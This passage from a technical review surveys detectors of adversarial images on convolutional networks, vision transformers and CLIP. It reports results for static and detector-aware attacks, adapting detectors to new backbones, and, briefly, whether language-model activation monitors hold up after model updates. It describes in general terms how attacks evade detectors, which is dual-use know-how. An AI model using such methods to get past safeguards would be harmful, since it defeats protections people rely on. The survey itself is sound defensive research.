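where d is the length of a key. The layer then averages the values v_j with these weights. The weights for all pairs of tokens form the attention map, which records how much the class token drew on each patch. A standard convolutional network keeps no such record.

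Sun, Nwodo and colleagues (2024), in *ViTGuard*, built one detector on the attention map and one on the class token. Both start with a masked autoencoder, a network trained on clean images to fill in hidden patches. It hides a random half of the patches and rebuilds them from the rest, which removes part of any perturbation. The classifier then processes the original image x and the rebuilt image x′, and the scores measure how far its internal signals move:

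s_attention(x) = ‖attn(x) − attn(x′)‖₂

s_class(x) = ‖cls(x) − cls(x′)‖₂

Here cls is the class token at a chosen layer, and attn is the class token's attention to each patch, accumulated over all layers up to that one. The method accumulates attention by averaging each layer's attention map with the identity matrix and multiplying the results. The identity matrix represents the residual connection, through which each token keeps its own content. If the class token's attention weights in one layer are 0.2 for itself and 0.6 and 0.2 for two patches, the averaged weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

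Transformers also lack things that older detectors relied on. One detector that Sun and colleagues discuss looks for unusual values as they pass from a convolutional layer through its activation function to the next layer, and a transformer has no such sequence. Other detectors have to be rebuilt for transformers. To use its recovery testing on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer with 12 blocks, *A Few Large Shifts* had to condense each block's 197 tokens, with 768 values apiece, into six chunks. The detector needed 80 small recovery networks, including 14 for the first layer, and all 80 together had a third as many parameters as the classifier. Some transformers, such as the Swin Transformer, don't have a class token either.

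Attention also gives attackers something new to exploit. The Patch-Fool attack changes only a few image patches, by any amount, and uses attention scores to maximize the damage. On a transformer with 196 patches, changing four cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.4% to 29.0%.

### Older detectors on transformers

Sun and colleagues tested six older detectors on two transformers that differed in patch size. The table gives the AUROC for two of the six and for their own two detectors. These results are for the transformer with 16-pixel patches on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The first detector combines kernel density with a measure of how much the prediction varies when random units are switched off.

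| Attack | Density and uncertainty | Local intrinsic dimensionality | Attention map | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PGD | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| PGD computed on a ResNet | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Patch-Fool | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

Sun and colleagues say that detectors designed for convolutional networks lose much of their performance on transformers. These tests include no convolutional network, so they can't confirm a loss. Local intrinsic dimensionality may even have done better on the transformer, where its CIFAR-10 AUROC was 0.93 against the fast gradient sign method and 0.83 against PGD. *A Few Large Shifts* lists 0.74 and 0.68 for the 110-layer ResNet. The perturbation budgets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest a large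 loss.

A more controlled experiment kept the transformer and the masked autoencoder fixed and changed only the signal that the detector compared. Against PGD, the attention map and the class token had AUROCs above 0.99, while the class probabilities reached at most 0.90. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the AUROCs were 0.95 for the class probabilities, 0.94 for the attention map and 0.99 for the class token. Internal signals were therefore usually better for detection than the class probabilities on this transformer. The same might be true of the last features of a convolutional network, which Sun and colleagues did not test in this way.

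The attention map's usefulness for detection also depended on the transformer's design. On CaiT, a transformer that adds the class token only in its last layers, the attention detector's AUROC fell to between 0.69 and 0.79, while the class-token detector's stayed between 0.90 and 1.00. The best layer to read also varied with the dataset. Using the fast gradient sign method as a trial attack, Sun and colleagues chose the last layer for both CIFAR datasets but the second layer for Tiny-ImageNet.

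### Convolutional networks and transformers side by side

The best direct comparison comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain*, which tested nine detectors on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. All three classifiers were pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned for the same number of epochs on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, a set of mammal photographs in 45 classes, and six classes from ImageNet. The attacks were PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and AutoAttack, each with perturbation budgets of 8 and 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

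The results are F1 scores, not AUROCs. With P as the share of alarms that are genuine and R as the share of adversarial inputs caught,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A useful detector needs an F1 score above 0.67, because a detector that flags every input gets that score when half the inputs are adversarial (precision 0.5, recall 1). For each combination of classifier, dataset and attack, the study used the threshold that gave the highest F1 score, which inflates every detector's score. The table averages the scores over all datasets, attacks and budgets.

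| Detector | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Label changes when patches are shuffled | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Label changes when some frequencies are filtered out | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Nearest neighbours at several layers | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Deep neural rejection | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
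| Nearest neighbours, refined features | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Deep neural rejection, refined features | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Eight of the nine detectors did best on the transformer, including feature squeezing, which the table omits. Neither depth nor size explains the ranking, since ResNet-50 has the most layers and VGG-16 has the most parameters. The study did not match the classifiers for accuracy, so the transformer's lead could come from its design, its accuracy or its pre-training.

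The gap is largest for the maximum softmax probability. Its scores on the convolutional networks fall far below 0.67, the score from flagging every input. The attacks probably drove the wrong class's probability to almost exactly 1 on these networks, so that no threshold for low confidence could catch them. The same attacks left the transformer less confident on adversarial inputs than on clean ones. Transformers don't always behave this way, as feature squeezing's collapse on the CIFAR-100 transformers showed.

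The shuffling detector may have improved for a different reason. A transformer treats the image as a collection of patches, so rearranging them might change its predictions for clean images less, which would reduce false alarms.

#### One detector that failed on the transformer

Deep neural rejection trains a support vector machine at each of several layers. These classifiers separate classes by their distance from selected examples. Another support vector machine combines their outputs and rejects inputs on which the layers disagree. On ViT-B/16, the method's F1 score was between 0.66 and 0.69 in every test, about what it would get by flagging every input. On ResNet-50, its F1 score averaged 0.98 for the mammals and 0.99 for ImageNet, but only 0.67 for CIFAR-10.

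The detector failed because of how the transformer arranges its features, not because they lacked information. *Pulling Back the Curtain* trains auxiliary networks on clean images to tighten the features at intermediate layers. The training rule replaces the usual cos θ with cos(θ + m), where θ is the angle between an image's features and the centre of its class, and m is a fixed margin. The features must then lie closer to their own class than correct classification requires. With these refined features, the same detector averaged 0.96 on the transformer.

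Refinement lowered the average where the original features already suited the detector. On ResNet-50, it fell from 0.98 to 0.92 for the mammals and from 0.99 to 0.94 for ImageNet. As in the tests by Krumpl and colleagues, the results depended largely on how well the detector matched the classifier.

#### A detector that did worse on ViT-B/16

Unlike most of the detectors above, the combined score in *A Few Large Shifts*, which measures inconsistencies between layers, was less effective on a transformer than on convolutional networks. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC on four convolutional networks was between 0.93 and 0.99 against the fast gradient sign method and between 0.96 and 0.99 against PGD. On ViT-B/16, it was 0.88 against the fast gradient sign method and 0.85 against PGD.

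The attack budgets differed between the transformer and the convolutional networks, which could explain the gap for the fast gradient sign method but probably not the gap for PGD. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the fast gradient sign method had a budget of 0.03 on the transformer and 0.05 on the convolutional networks. PGD had a larger budget on the transformer (0.03 compared with 0.02), which should have made it easier to detect, since the combined score on the 110-layer ResNet generally rose with the budget. Condensing each block's 197 tokens into six chunks may have discarded useful detail.

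On the transformer, the detector's AUROC against Carlini and Wagner's attack rounded to 1.00 on both CIFAR datasets, so the detector's disadvantage depends on the attack.

#### Three transformers, one linear layer

*PROTEGO* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on the class token's output for clean and adversarial ImageNet photographs. The detector is a single linear layer, so it can only separate the two groups with a flat boundary. The table summarises its AUROC over six attacks.

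| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Average AUROC | Lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 79.3% | 0.992 | 0.979 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 0.959 | 0.925 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 72.3% | 0.990 | 0.950 |

The success of such a simple detector suggests that the attacks shift the class token in a consistent way. But a model's accuracy doesn't predict how well the detector works on it. DeiT-Tiny, the smallest and least accurate of the three, had the highest or joint highest AUROC for four of the six attacks. Larger models gave no steady benefit, either here or among the three sizes of DINOv2.

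DeiT-Tiny was also the easiest to attack. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 89% of its images, compared with 33% for ViT-B/16, and an attack that moves the features further may be easier to detect. ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 are more similar to each other, with the same number of blocks but different patch sizes. Detection was better on ViT-B/16, which has the smaller patches, for every attack, but ViT-B/16 was also more accurate.

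Wu and colleagues compare their detector only with local intrinsic dimensionality, and that comparison may be unreliable. Three of the six AUROCs they report for local intrinsic dimensionality on ViT-B/32 match, to four decimal places, those that Sun and colleagues reported for Tiny-ImageNet, a different dataset.

### Images that only the classifier recognises

In July 2026, a study of an unusual kind of input produced a counterexample to the idea that transformer features are easier to guard. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual attack. Instead of a small change that alters the classifier's answer, it makes a large change that leaves the answer correct while people can no longer recognise the image:

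‖x′ − x‖₂ > ε_l and f(x′) = y

Here ε_l is the smallest distance allowed from the original image, not the largest. At each step, the attack changes the image in the direction that lowers the loss for its true class y. If the result is closer than ε_l, the attack pushes it back out to that distance. After 60 steps the photograph can look like coloured noise, but the classifier still gives the right label with a confidence of about 1.

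Borji applied the Mahalanobis detector to two CIFAR-10 classifiers, an 18-layer ResNet and a small vision transformer, with thresholds that allowed false alarms on 5% of clean images. The last column shows how often five volunteers recognised the images made for the ResNet.

| ε_l | Detected from ResNet-18's last features | Detected from the transformer's class token | Recognised by people |
|---|---|---|---|
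| 1 | 100% | 1% | 88% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 14% | 88% |
| 5 | 100% | 33% | 63% |
| 8 | 100% | 41% | 37% |
| 16 | 100% | 50% | 8% |

For the smallest change, the detector using the transformer's class token flagged altered images less often than clean ones. The detector using maximum softmax probability caught none of the altered images on either classifier, as expected, because the attack maximises confidence.

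Another result on the ResNet may help explain why the class token is less useful for detection. A detector that compared the directions of feature vectors with those of clean training images, ignoring their lengths, caught none of the altered images. The attack may therefore have lengthened the feature vectors while keeping their directions normal, which would produce a large Mahalanobis distance. Vision transformers usually rescale the class token to a standard size just before the final step. If the one tested here does too, rescaling would remove the extra length before the detector could measure it. Borji did not test this explanation.

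The result applies only partly to ordinary attacks. The classifier labels these images correctly, so they aren't adversarial inputs in the usual sense. An ordinary attack pushes features towards a wrong class instead of deeper into the correct one. On the ResNet, the Mahalanobis detector also caught 98% of ordinary PGD inputs, but Borji gives no matching figure for the transformer. The 50% is a detection rate at one threshold, and it would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.88 if both sets of scores followed normal distributions with equal variance.

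The transformer was not a strong example of its kind either. It had six blocks and 1.8 million parameters, and Borji trained it from scratch on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 93.5% for the ResNet. The experiment is evidence against the claim that newer designs are easier to guard, but not against the claim that more accurate classifiers are, because the more accurate ResNet was easier to guard.

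### CLIP as the classifier under attack

CLIP is a vision-language model trained to give an image and its caption similar feature vectors. It can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's vector with those of prompts such as "a photo of a ship", one for each class, and selecting the class with the most similar vector.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, use the same ability for detection. Their detector compares the image with a separate set of general prompts that don't name the dataset's classes. If z(x) is the image's vector and t_i the vector of prompt i, both scaled to length 1, the response to that prompt is

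s_i(x) = t_i · z(x)

An attack has to change the image's similarity to a few class prompts, but moving z(x) also changes its similarity to all the others. The detector summarises the resulting pattern in several ways:

- how strongly the image responds to each of seven categories of prompt
- how far those responses lie from the ones clean images give, measured by a Mahalanobis distance
- whether related prompts get similar responses
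- how much the responses change when the image is slightly transformed.

A small trained network turns these measurements into one score.

The detector checks whether related prompts have similar responses. It links each prompt to its nearest neighbours and adds up A_ij (s_i − s_j)² over the linked pairs, where A_ij is the strength of the link and s_i is the response for prompt i. Suppose two prompts with a link of strength 1 have responses of 0.30 and 0.28 for a clean image. The pair adds 0.0004 to the sum. If an attack lowers the second response to 0.18, the pair adds 0.0144, which is 36 times as much.

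Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested CLIP-style models with ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) as backbones. They report strong detection of attacks included in the detector's training and substantial detection of attacks left out of it. The response profile also did better than detectors based on distances between image vectors. The attacks target the same CLIP model that supplies the responses, so this is an internal detector and its success bears on whether newer classifiers are easier to guard. CLIP provides a large set of meaningful reference points to compare an image with, while an ordinary classifier has only its own classes.

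### CLIP as an outside guard

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi et al., 2026) uses CLIP to detect attacks on other classifiers. The detector needs no access to those classifiers and no adversarial examples for training. Perturbations too small for people to notice shift CLIP's image vector in a fairly consistent direction, and the detector uses this shift to identify them.

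A first version measured how close an image's vector was to where the vectors of strongly attacked images end up. On Tiny-ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.94 against the fast gradient sign method and 0.89 against PGD, but only 0.66 against Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.67 against DeepFool. The last two attacks search for very small changes, which presumably move CLIP's vector less.

The full method measures an image's similarity to ten prompts that describe damage, including "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". From 200 clean images, it learns the average and spread of each similarity, and the combination of the ten that varies most among those images. A new image's score is its value on that combination. The wording of the prompts matters, because at least one prompt with much the same meaning separated clean and attacked images poorly.

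Krakover and colleagues tested the method on two residual networks (ResNet-34 and Wide-ResNet), a transformer (DeiT-Small) and ConvNeXt-Tiny. It had the best average result on the first three and the second best on ConvNeXt-Tiny. The competing methods included a Mahalanobis detector that uses the protected classifier's own features. So an outside model can beat an internal detector first published in 2018 on both convolutional networks and a transformer.

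To test whether a newer outside model is better at detecting adversarial images, an experiment would have to keep the classifier and the attacked images fixed and replace an older outside model with a newer one. Krakover and colleagues instead used CLIP throughout and changed the classifier.

A large outside model doesn't always beat a good internal detector either. *A Few Large Shifts* compares its internal detector's combined score with BEYOND, which uses a separate pre-trained image model to check whether an image's features stay consistent when the image is altered. With the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, BEYOND's AUROC was 0.010 lower than the internal detector's against the fast gradient sign method, but 0.033 higher against an attack that only queries the classifier's outputs. With DenseNet-121 on ImageNet, it was 0.037 lower against PGD and 0.043 higher against Carlini and Wagner's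 attack. On the ResNet, BEYOND added about 12 times as many parameters as the classifier has, while the internal detector added 1.5 times as many.

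## What happens to an existing detector when the classifier is replaced?

When a classifier is replaced, a detector that runs outside it can stay in place, but one that reads its activations can't, because the new network produces different activations. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) objected that each activation-based detector applies only to one specific classifier. So even if a better classifier allows a better detector, the old activation-based detector doesn't fit the new classifier.

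### Why activations don't carry over

The most obvious obstacle is that the new classifier may produce a different number of features. ResNet-18 produces 64, 128, 256 and 512 features at the ends of its four stages, while MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, produces 24, 32, 96 and 1,280 at comparable positions. A detector built for one therefore can't take the other's features as input.

ResNet-34 has the same feature counts as ResNet-18, but a detector built for one won't necessarily work on the other. Training starts from random weights, so the same unit can end up responding to different things in the two networks. Swapping two units in a layer, together with their weights, leaves all the classifier's answers unchanged but can change the detector's score. If the score is 2h₁ − h₂, an image with features (3, 1) scores 5, but after the swap its features are (1, 3) and it scores −1.

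Separately trained networks differ by more than the order of their units. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks of the same design on ImageNet from different random starts, and the networks' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. When they paired each unit in one network with its closest match in another, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3. Groups of units often carried the same information in both networks but divided it differently, and some features appeared in only one network.

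*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent overall similarity between models to their width and depth. The similarity that remains after correcting for this is local, meaning that different models tend to give an input the same neighbours. A detector might therefore transfer better if it described an input by its similarity to a fixed set of other inputs, called anchors.

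*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested whether probes, small classifiers that read a language model's activations, can be moved from one model to another. A probe moved from a model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion reached an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. The test used exam questions, not adversarial inputs, so it shows only that this kind of transfer is possible.

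### Adapting a detector to a new backbone

In *GraphRectify* (October 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested whether detectors of adversarial images could be reused with a different classifier. They moved detectors from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34, from ResNet-34 to ResNet-18, and from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2, using CIFAR-10, STL-10 (another set of photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (digits from house numbers).

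Their detector reads four positions in the backbone. At each one, a projection layer turns the features into a node, a list of 128 numbers. A graph module links the nodes according to their cosine similarity and mixes information between them, and a small readout network turns the result into a score. After a change of backbone, the adaptation works as follows:

1. Freeze both classifiers, the graph module and the readout network.
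2. Give the new backbone its own projection layers, which produce nodes of the right size.
3. Run each image through the old backbone too, and pair its four nodes with the new ones.
4. Correct each new node with a small network R, the rectifier, which receives both nodes of the pair.
5. Train only the new projection layers and the rectifiers, using clean images and PGD attacks on the new classifier.

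The correction in step 4 is

ṽ = v_new + 0.1 · tanh( R(v_new, v_old) )

Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, no number in the node can change by more than 0.1. The projection layers normalise their output to a typical size of about 1 at the start of training, so these changes are small.

The main ongoing drawback is that the old backbone has to process every image for as long as the detector is in use. This matters most when the new network is smaller. A defender who switched from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2 to save computation would use more than before, because both networks would have to run.

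The table gives the AUROC of five detector variants, averaged over the datasets, five amounts of training data and four detector-aware attacks.

| Detector | ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 | ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector, unchanged | 0.444 | 0.311 | 0.141 | 0.299 |
| Trained afresh | 0.855 | 0.883 | 0.781 | 0.840 |
| Adapted, without rectifiers | 0.853 | 0.885 | 0.717 | 0.819 |
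| Adapted, old backbone's nodes set to zero | 0.851 | 0.884 | 0.720 | 0.819 |
| Adapted, complete | 0.879 | 0.900 | 0.850 | 0.877 |

The unchanged detector does worse than guessing, but this doesn't mean the new backbone reverses the old signals. The attacks are designed to lower the detector's score, so even a detector with no useful signal can end up well below 0.5. For MobileNetV2, the "unchanged" detector also had random projection layers because the sizes don't match.

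The complete adapted detector beat a freshly trained one by 0.037 on average, and it was ahead for all three random seeds. It led by 0.035 to 0.064 against the three iterative attacks and tied against the fast gradient sign method.

The gain may not come from reusing what the old detector learned. Without the old backbone's nodes, the adapted detector keeps the same frozen graph module but scores 0.819, lower than a freshly trained detector. The advantage appears only when the old backbone also processes the image. An attack on the new classifier may disturb the old one less, and the rectifiers could use that difference. A fairer comparison would also give the freshly trained detector access to the old backbone.

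The attacks may also have been weaker against the complete version. The method blocks gradients through the old backbone's nodes. If the attacks left that block in place, they had no gradients to guide changes to those nodes that would evade the detector.

#### Why fresh training wins with 1% of the data

With 1% of the training data, a detector trained from scratch scores 0.789 and the adapted detector scores 0.764. With 5% or more, the adapted detector scores higher, by about 0.03 at 5% and 0.07 with all the data.

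The adapted detector does worse overall at 1% because of CIFAR-10, where it scores 0.826 against 0.867 for fresh training, and especially STL-10, where it scores 0.564 against 0.727. On SVHN, it still scores much higher than fresh training, with 0.903 against 0.771.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest that a few examples are not enough to fit the projection layers and rectifiers reliably, and that the freshly trained detector is simpler. But it isn't smaller, because fresh training has to fit the graph module and readout network instead of the rectifiers, and each set has about 100,000 weights.

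The number of training steps may matter more. One per cent of the training images is 420 for CIFAR-10 and 91 for STL-10. With batches of 128 images and five passes over the data, CIFAR-10 had about 20 weight updates and STL-10 had five. SVHN is larger and got 30 passes, so it had well over a hundred updates. An adapted detector's new projection layers must also learn to produce nodes that suit a frozen readout network, while fresh training can adjust both at once. On STL-10, all three adapted versions scored about 0.56 with one per cent of the data, so the problem was not specific to the rectifiers. Longer training on the same images would show whether the detectors need more images or just more updates.

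#### A comparison of depths

The freshly trained detectors performed worse on classifiers with more layers, a pattern the paper doesn't stress. Their average AUROC was 0.883 on ResNet-18, 0.855 on ResNet-34 and 0.781 on MobileNetV2, which has 53 layers. If greater depth made classifiers better, the inheritance argument would lead us to expect the opposite.

The difference of 0.028 between the two ResNets could easily be chance, since the standard deviation over three seeds was 0.020 for ResNet-18 and 0.031 for ResNet-34. MobileNetV2's deficit of about 0.1 is much larger than these standard deviations, but that network also has a different design and far fewer features at the first three reading positions.

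The fixed reading positions put the deeper ResNet at a disadvantage too. ResNet-34's extra layers lie inside its four stages, and the detector reads only the end of each stage. It gets four nodes from either network, so the extra layers can help only by making an attack's effect clearer at those four points. The experiment shows no sign that they do. It also can't separate the effect of depth from that of accuracy, because the paper reports only one clean accuracy, 85.0%, averaged over all the target classifiers.

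### Detectors that don't read activations

A detector that takes little or nothing from inside the classifier avoids the alignment problem. Han, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples*, use only the label y that the protected classifier assigns. A second, auxiliary model g then supplies its probability for that label:

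s(x) = 1 − g_y(x)

If the attack misleads the classifier but not the auxiliary model, g_y(x) is low and the score is high. With a large vision transformer as the auxiliary model, the average AUROC over ten static attacks on CIFAR-10 was 0.993 for both a normally trained VGG-19 with 92.2% clean accuracy and an adversarially trained VGG-19 with 74.2%. Feature squeezing, which depends on the classifier's own probabilities, fell from 0.824 with the first network to 0.638 with the second.

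The classifier's accuracy would matter more in deployment than in this test, which included only clean images that the classifier labelled correctly. When a classifier mislabels a clean image, an accurate auxiliary model will usually give a different label, which triggers a false alarm. The two VGG-19 networks mislabel about 8% and 26% of clean images, so the less accurate one would cause many more false alarms.

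The detector can also improve with a better auxiliary model. For the normally trained VGG-19, the AUROC was 0.951 when the auxiliary model was an adversarially trained ResNet-34 (83.4% accuracy) and 0.993 when it was the transformer (98.4% accuracy). Han and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to both the transformer's accuracy and its different design.

Upgrading the classifier could remove the difference in design between it and the detector's auxiliary model. When Han and colleagues used a normally trained ResNet-34 as the auxiliary model, it often gave high confidence to the wrong labels, because attacks on one convolutional network tend to work on another. Similarly, a transformer may no longer be a good auxiliary model if the defender replaces VGG-19 with a transformer. Han and colleagues tested only convolutional networks as protected classifiers, so their results don't show how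 serious this problem would be.

An older method uses nothing from the protected classifier, not even the label. *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (Moitra, Kim and Panda, 2022) trained a separate network with three layers and 5,900 parameters to give attacked images larger activations than clean ones. On CIFAR-100, it reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 against the fast gradient sign method and ordinary PGD, whichever of several networks the attacks came from. Its AUROC was only 0.75 to 0.79 against Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 0.5, equal to chance, against one attack that searches for the smallest successful change.

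Those scores probably aren't ordinary AUROCs, because they vary with the detector's threshold and a true AUROC doesn't. Moitra and colleagues seem to have computed them from yes-or-no decisions. If the detector flags 5% of clean images, the maximum score would be 0.975, which many of the results reach.

Like the CLIP-based guard of Krakover and colleagues, such detectors survive an upgrade but can't inherit any improvement in the classifier's features.

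A detector can still depend on its classifier even if it doesn't read the classifier's activations. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) also compares a classifier's label with a second model's confidence in that label, and its detector reads no activations when in use. But the second model starts as a copy of the classifier and is trained on attacks that mislead that classifier. The copied weights can carry over the classifier's strengths, but a new classifier would require a new copy and more training.

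### What an upgrade requires

An internal detector first needs refitting on the new network's activations. A Mahalanobis detector needs new class means and a new covariance matrix, which require only labelled clean images. Once it has these, the order of the network's units doesn't affect the distances it computes. A detector trained on attacks also needs new attacks on the new classifier. The position where the old detector read activations may also be a poor choice for the new network, since the best position varied between networks and datasets in earlier tests.

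Even a modest update to a model can make it necessary to refit its detector. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested this by updating language models while keeping fixed the probes that detected harmful requests, private data and similar content in them. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further for a particular purpose, lowered the probes' AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Storing the weights with fewer bits did so in at most 3.3% of cases. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the models usually still contained the information but represented it differently.

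A detector can keep its AUROC when the classifier is replaced and still raise far too many false alarms, so its threshold needs separate attention. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set language-model probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the models without changing the probes or thresholds. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison.

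If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations is enough to cause that rise. When the scores of harmful and harmless prompts shift together, their ranking stays the same, so the problem doesn't show up in the AUROC. Recalculating the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false alarm rate back to its target without any new labels.

The image detectors also need a new threshold. In *GraphRectify*, the complete adapted detector had an AUROC of 0.877 but classified only 70.8% of inputs correctly at a fixed threshold of 0.5. If the scores for clean and adversarial inputs followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would classify about 79% correctly. Moitra and colleagues needed only 200 clean images to set a threshold for a new dataset.

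*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sets a new threshold for every batch of incoming images instead of storing one. The detector compares the batch's features with those of clean reference images, then shuffles the two groups many times to estimate how large a difference could arise by chance, which gives the threshold. This would still work after a change of backbone, but it tests whole batches and doesn't identify which images are adversarial.

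The defender then has to test the refitted detector with attacks made for the new classifier, since old attacks may no longer mislead the new classifier. The test should measure the false alarm rate at the chosen threshold as well as the AUROC, and include clean images that the new classifier gets wrong.

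## Do the gains survive an attacker who knows about the detector?

A refitted detector can do well against every static attack on the new classifier and still fail against an attacker who takes the detector into account. The CIFAR-10 tests by Roth and colleagues were an early sign of this. On more accurate classifiers, their detector did better against the static attack but worse against the detector-aware one.

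### How far the scores fall

Detectors that score very well against static attacks have repeatedly failed against attacks designed to evade the detector too. Carlini and Wagner showed this in 2017 by defeating all ten detectors they examined, and the pattern has continued with newer detectors.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (November 2026) aimed a separate attack at each of several detectors on an 18-layer residual network, with a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Energy is a score computed from all the logits, and the activation detector is a simple classifier trained on the network's activations. The table gives each detector's AUROC.

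| Dataset | Clean accuracy of the base classifier | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | Mahalanobis distance | Activation detector | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.7% | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 74.3% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

The defender can't fix an AUROC near zero by reversing the score, because the attacker would then push the score in the opposite direction. Even the activation detector, with an AUROC of 0.37 on STL-10, caught none of the attacks at a threshold that flags 5% of clean images.

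The verifier in the last column is the second model described earlier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on detector-aware attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left out that training on CIFAR-10, the verifier's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.01, so the weights copied from an accurate classifier gave it no protection by themselves.

Even with the training, the verifier accepted 57% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 at its chosen threshold. It accepted 96% when the attack had a Euclidean budget instead of the kind used in training. In an otherwise identical set-up, one variant of the training made the verifier more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images but lowered its AUROC under the detector-aware attack from 0.83 to 0.79.

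The activation-based detectors in *GraphRectify* were tested on similar networks and the same three datasets, and they did far better than the simple detector in the table. Their average AUROC was 0.84 after fresh training. Either they were much stronger detectors, or the attacks on them were weaker.

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, tested six network designs, from the 11-layer VGG-11 to the 50-layer ResNet-50. They used each design for a classifier and for a separate detector. The detectors read the image rather than the classifier's signals, so they can't gain from better signals in the classifier, but the results do show whether a deeper detector is harder to mislead. Against a static attack, all six detectors had an AUROC of 1.00 on every dataset. Against two detector-aware attacks on CIFAR-10, four detectors scored 0.00, while ResNet-50 scored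 about 0.15 and VGG-16 about 0.60.

Those two exceptions are the deepest networks of their families, but they are weak evidence that depth helps. VGG-16 has a third as many layers as ResNet-50 and did much better, and neither scored above 0.05 on the other two datasets. The VGG-16 classifier was also harder to attack in the first place. An ordinary static attack left it with 6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with less than 0.4% for the other five, so the attacks may have worked less well on it.

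Layer regression lost less performance than most detectors. Mumcu and Yilmaz found that its AUROC on a vision transformer fell from about 0.99 against static attacks to about 0.80 against an attacker who knew the detector. They also made the detector combine its early-layer features in a random order during use, and randomised defences are known to be hard to evaluate.

The AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 as the attacker's budget rose from 4 to 128 on the 0–255 scale. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the worst-case score cannot rise as the budget grows, and a budget of 128 is enough to turn any photograph into a uniform grey. The level scores therefore suggest that the attack missed the most damaging changes and that the true worst case is below 0.80.

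### When a detector has to catch every attack

Testing one static attack at a time can also make a detector look better than it is. In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) attacked each image in many ways with the same norm and budget, and counted a success only if the detector caught every attack that changed the classifier's label. This standard is much stricter, because a detector that catches each of four unrelated attacks 90% of the time catches all four on only 66% of images.

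They also varied the attacks' goal. The usual attack raises the classifier's loss, which tends to push an image well into a wrong class. Another kind raises the classifier's uncertainty, which leaves the image near a boundary between classes. The table compares attacks that use only the usual loss with the full set of attacks, for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Each figure is an average over four groups of attacks, three defined by a norm and one that rotates and shifts the image.

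| Detector | AUROC, usual loss only | AUROC, every attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and uncertainty | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Statistics of natural images | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| MagNet (autoencoders) | 0.65 | 0.65 |

AUROC fell by 0.13 to 0.15 for the three detectors that depend most on the classifier's signals, but by only about 0.04 for the detector based on image statistics, which doesn't use the classifier. Much of the drop for feature squeezing came from the attacks that raise uncertainty. When the attacks limited the change summed over all pixels, its AUROC was 0.93 against attacks using the usual loss and 0.74 against those that raise uncertainty.

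Granese and colleagues assume that the attackers don't know the detection method. Their figures are therefore a worst case over a set of static attacks, and an attacker who knew about the detector could lower them further.

### From a reliable detector to a robust classifier

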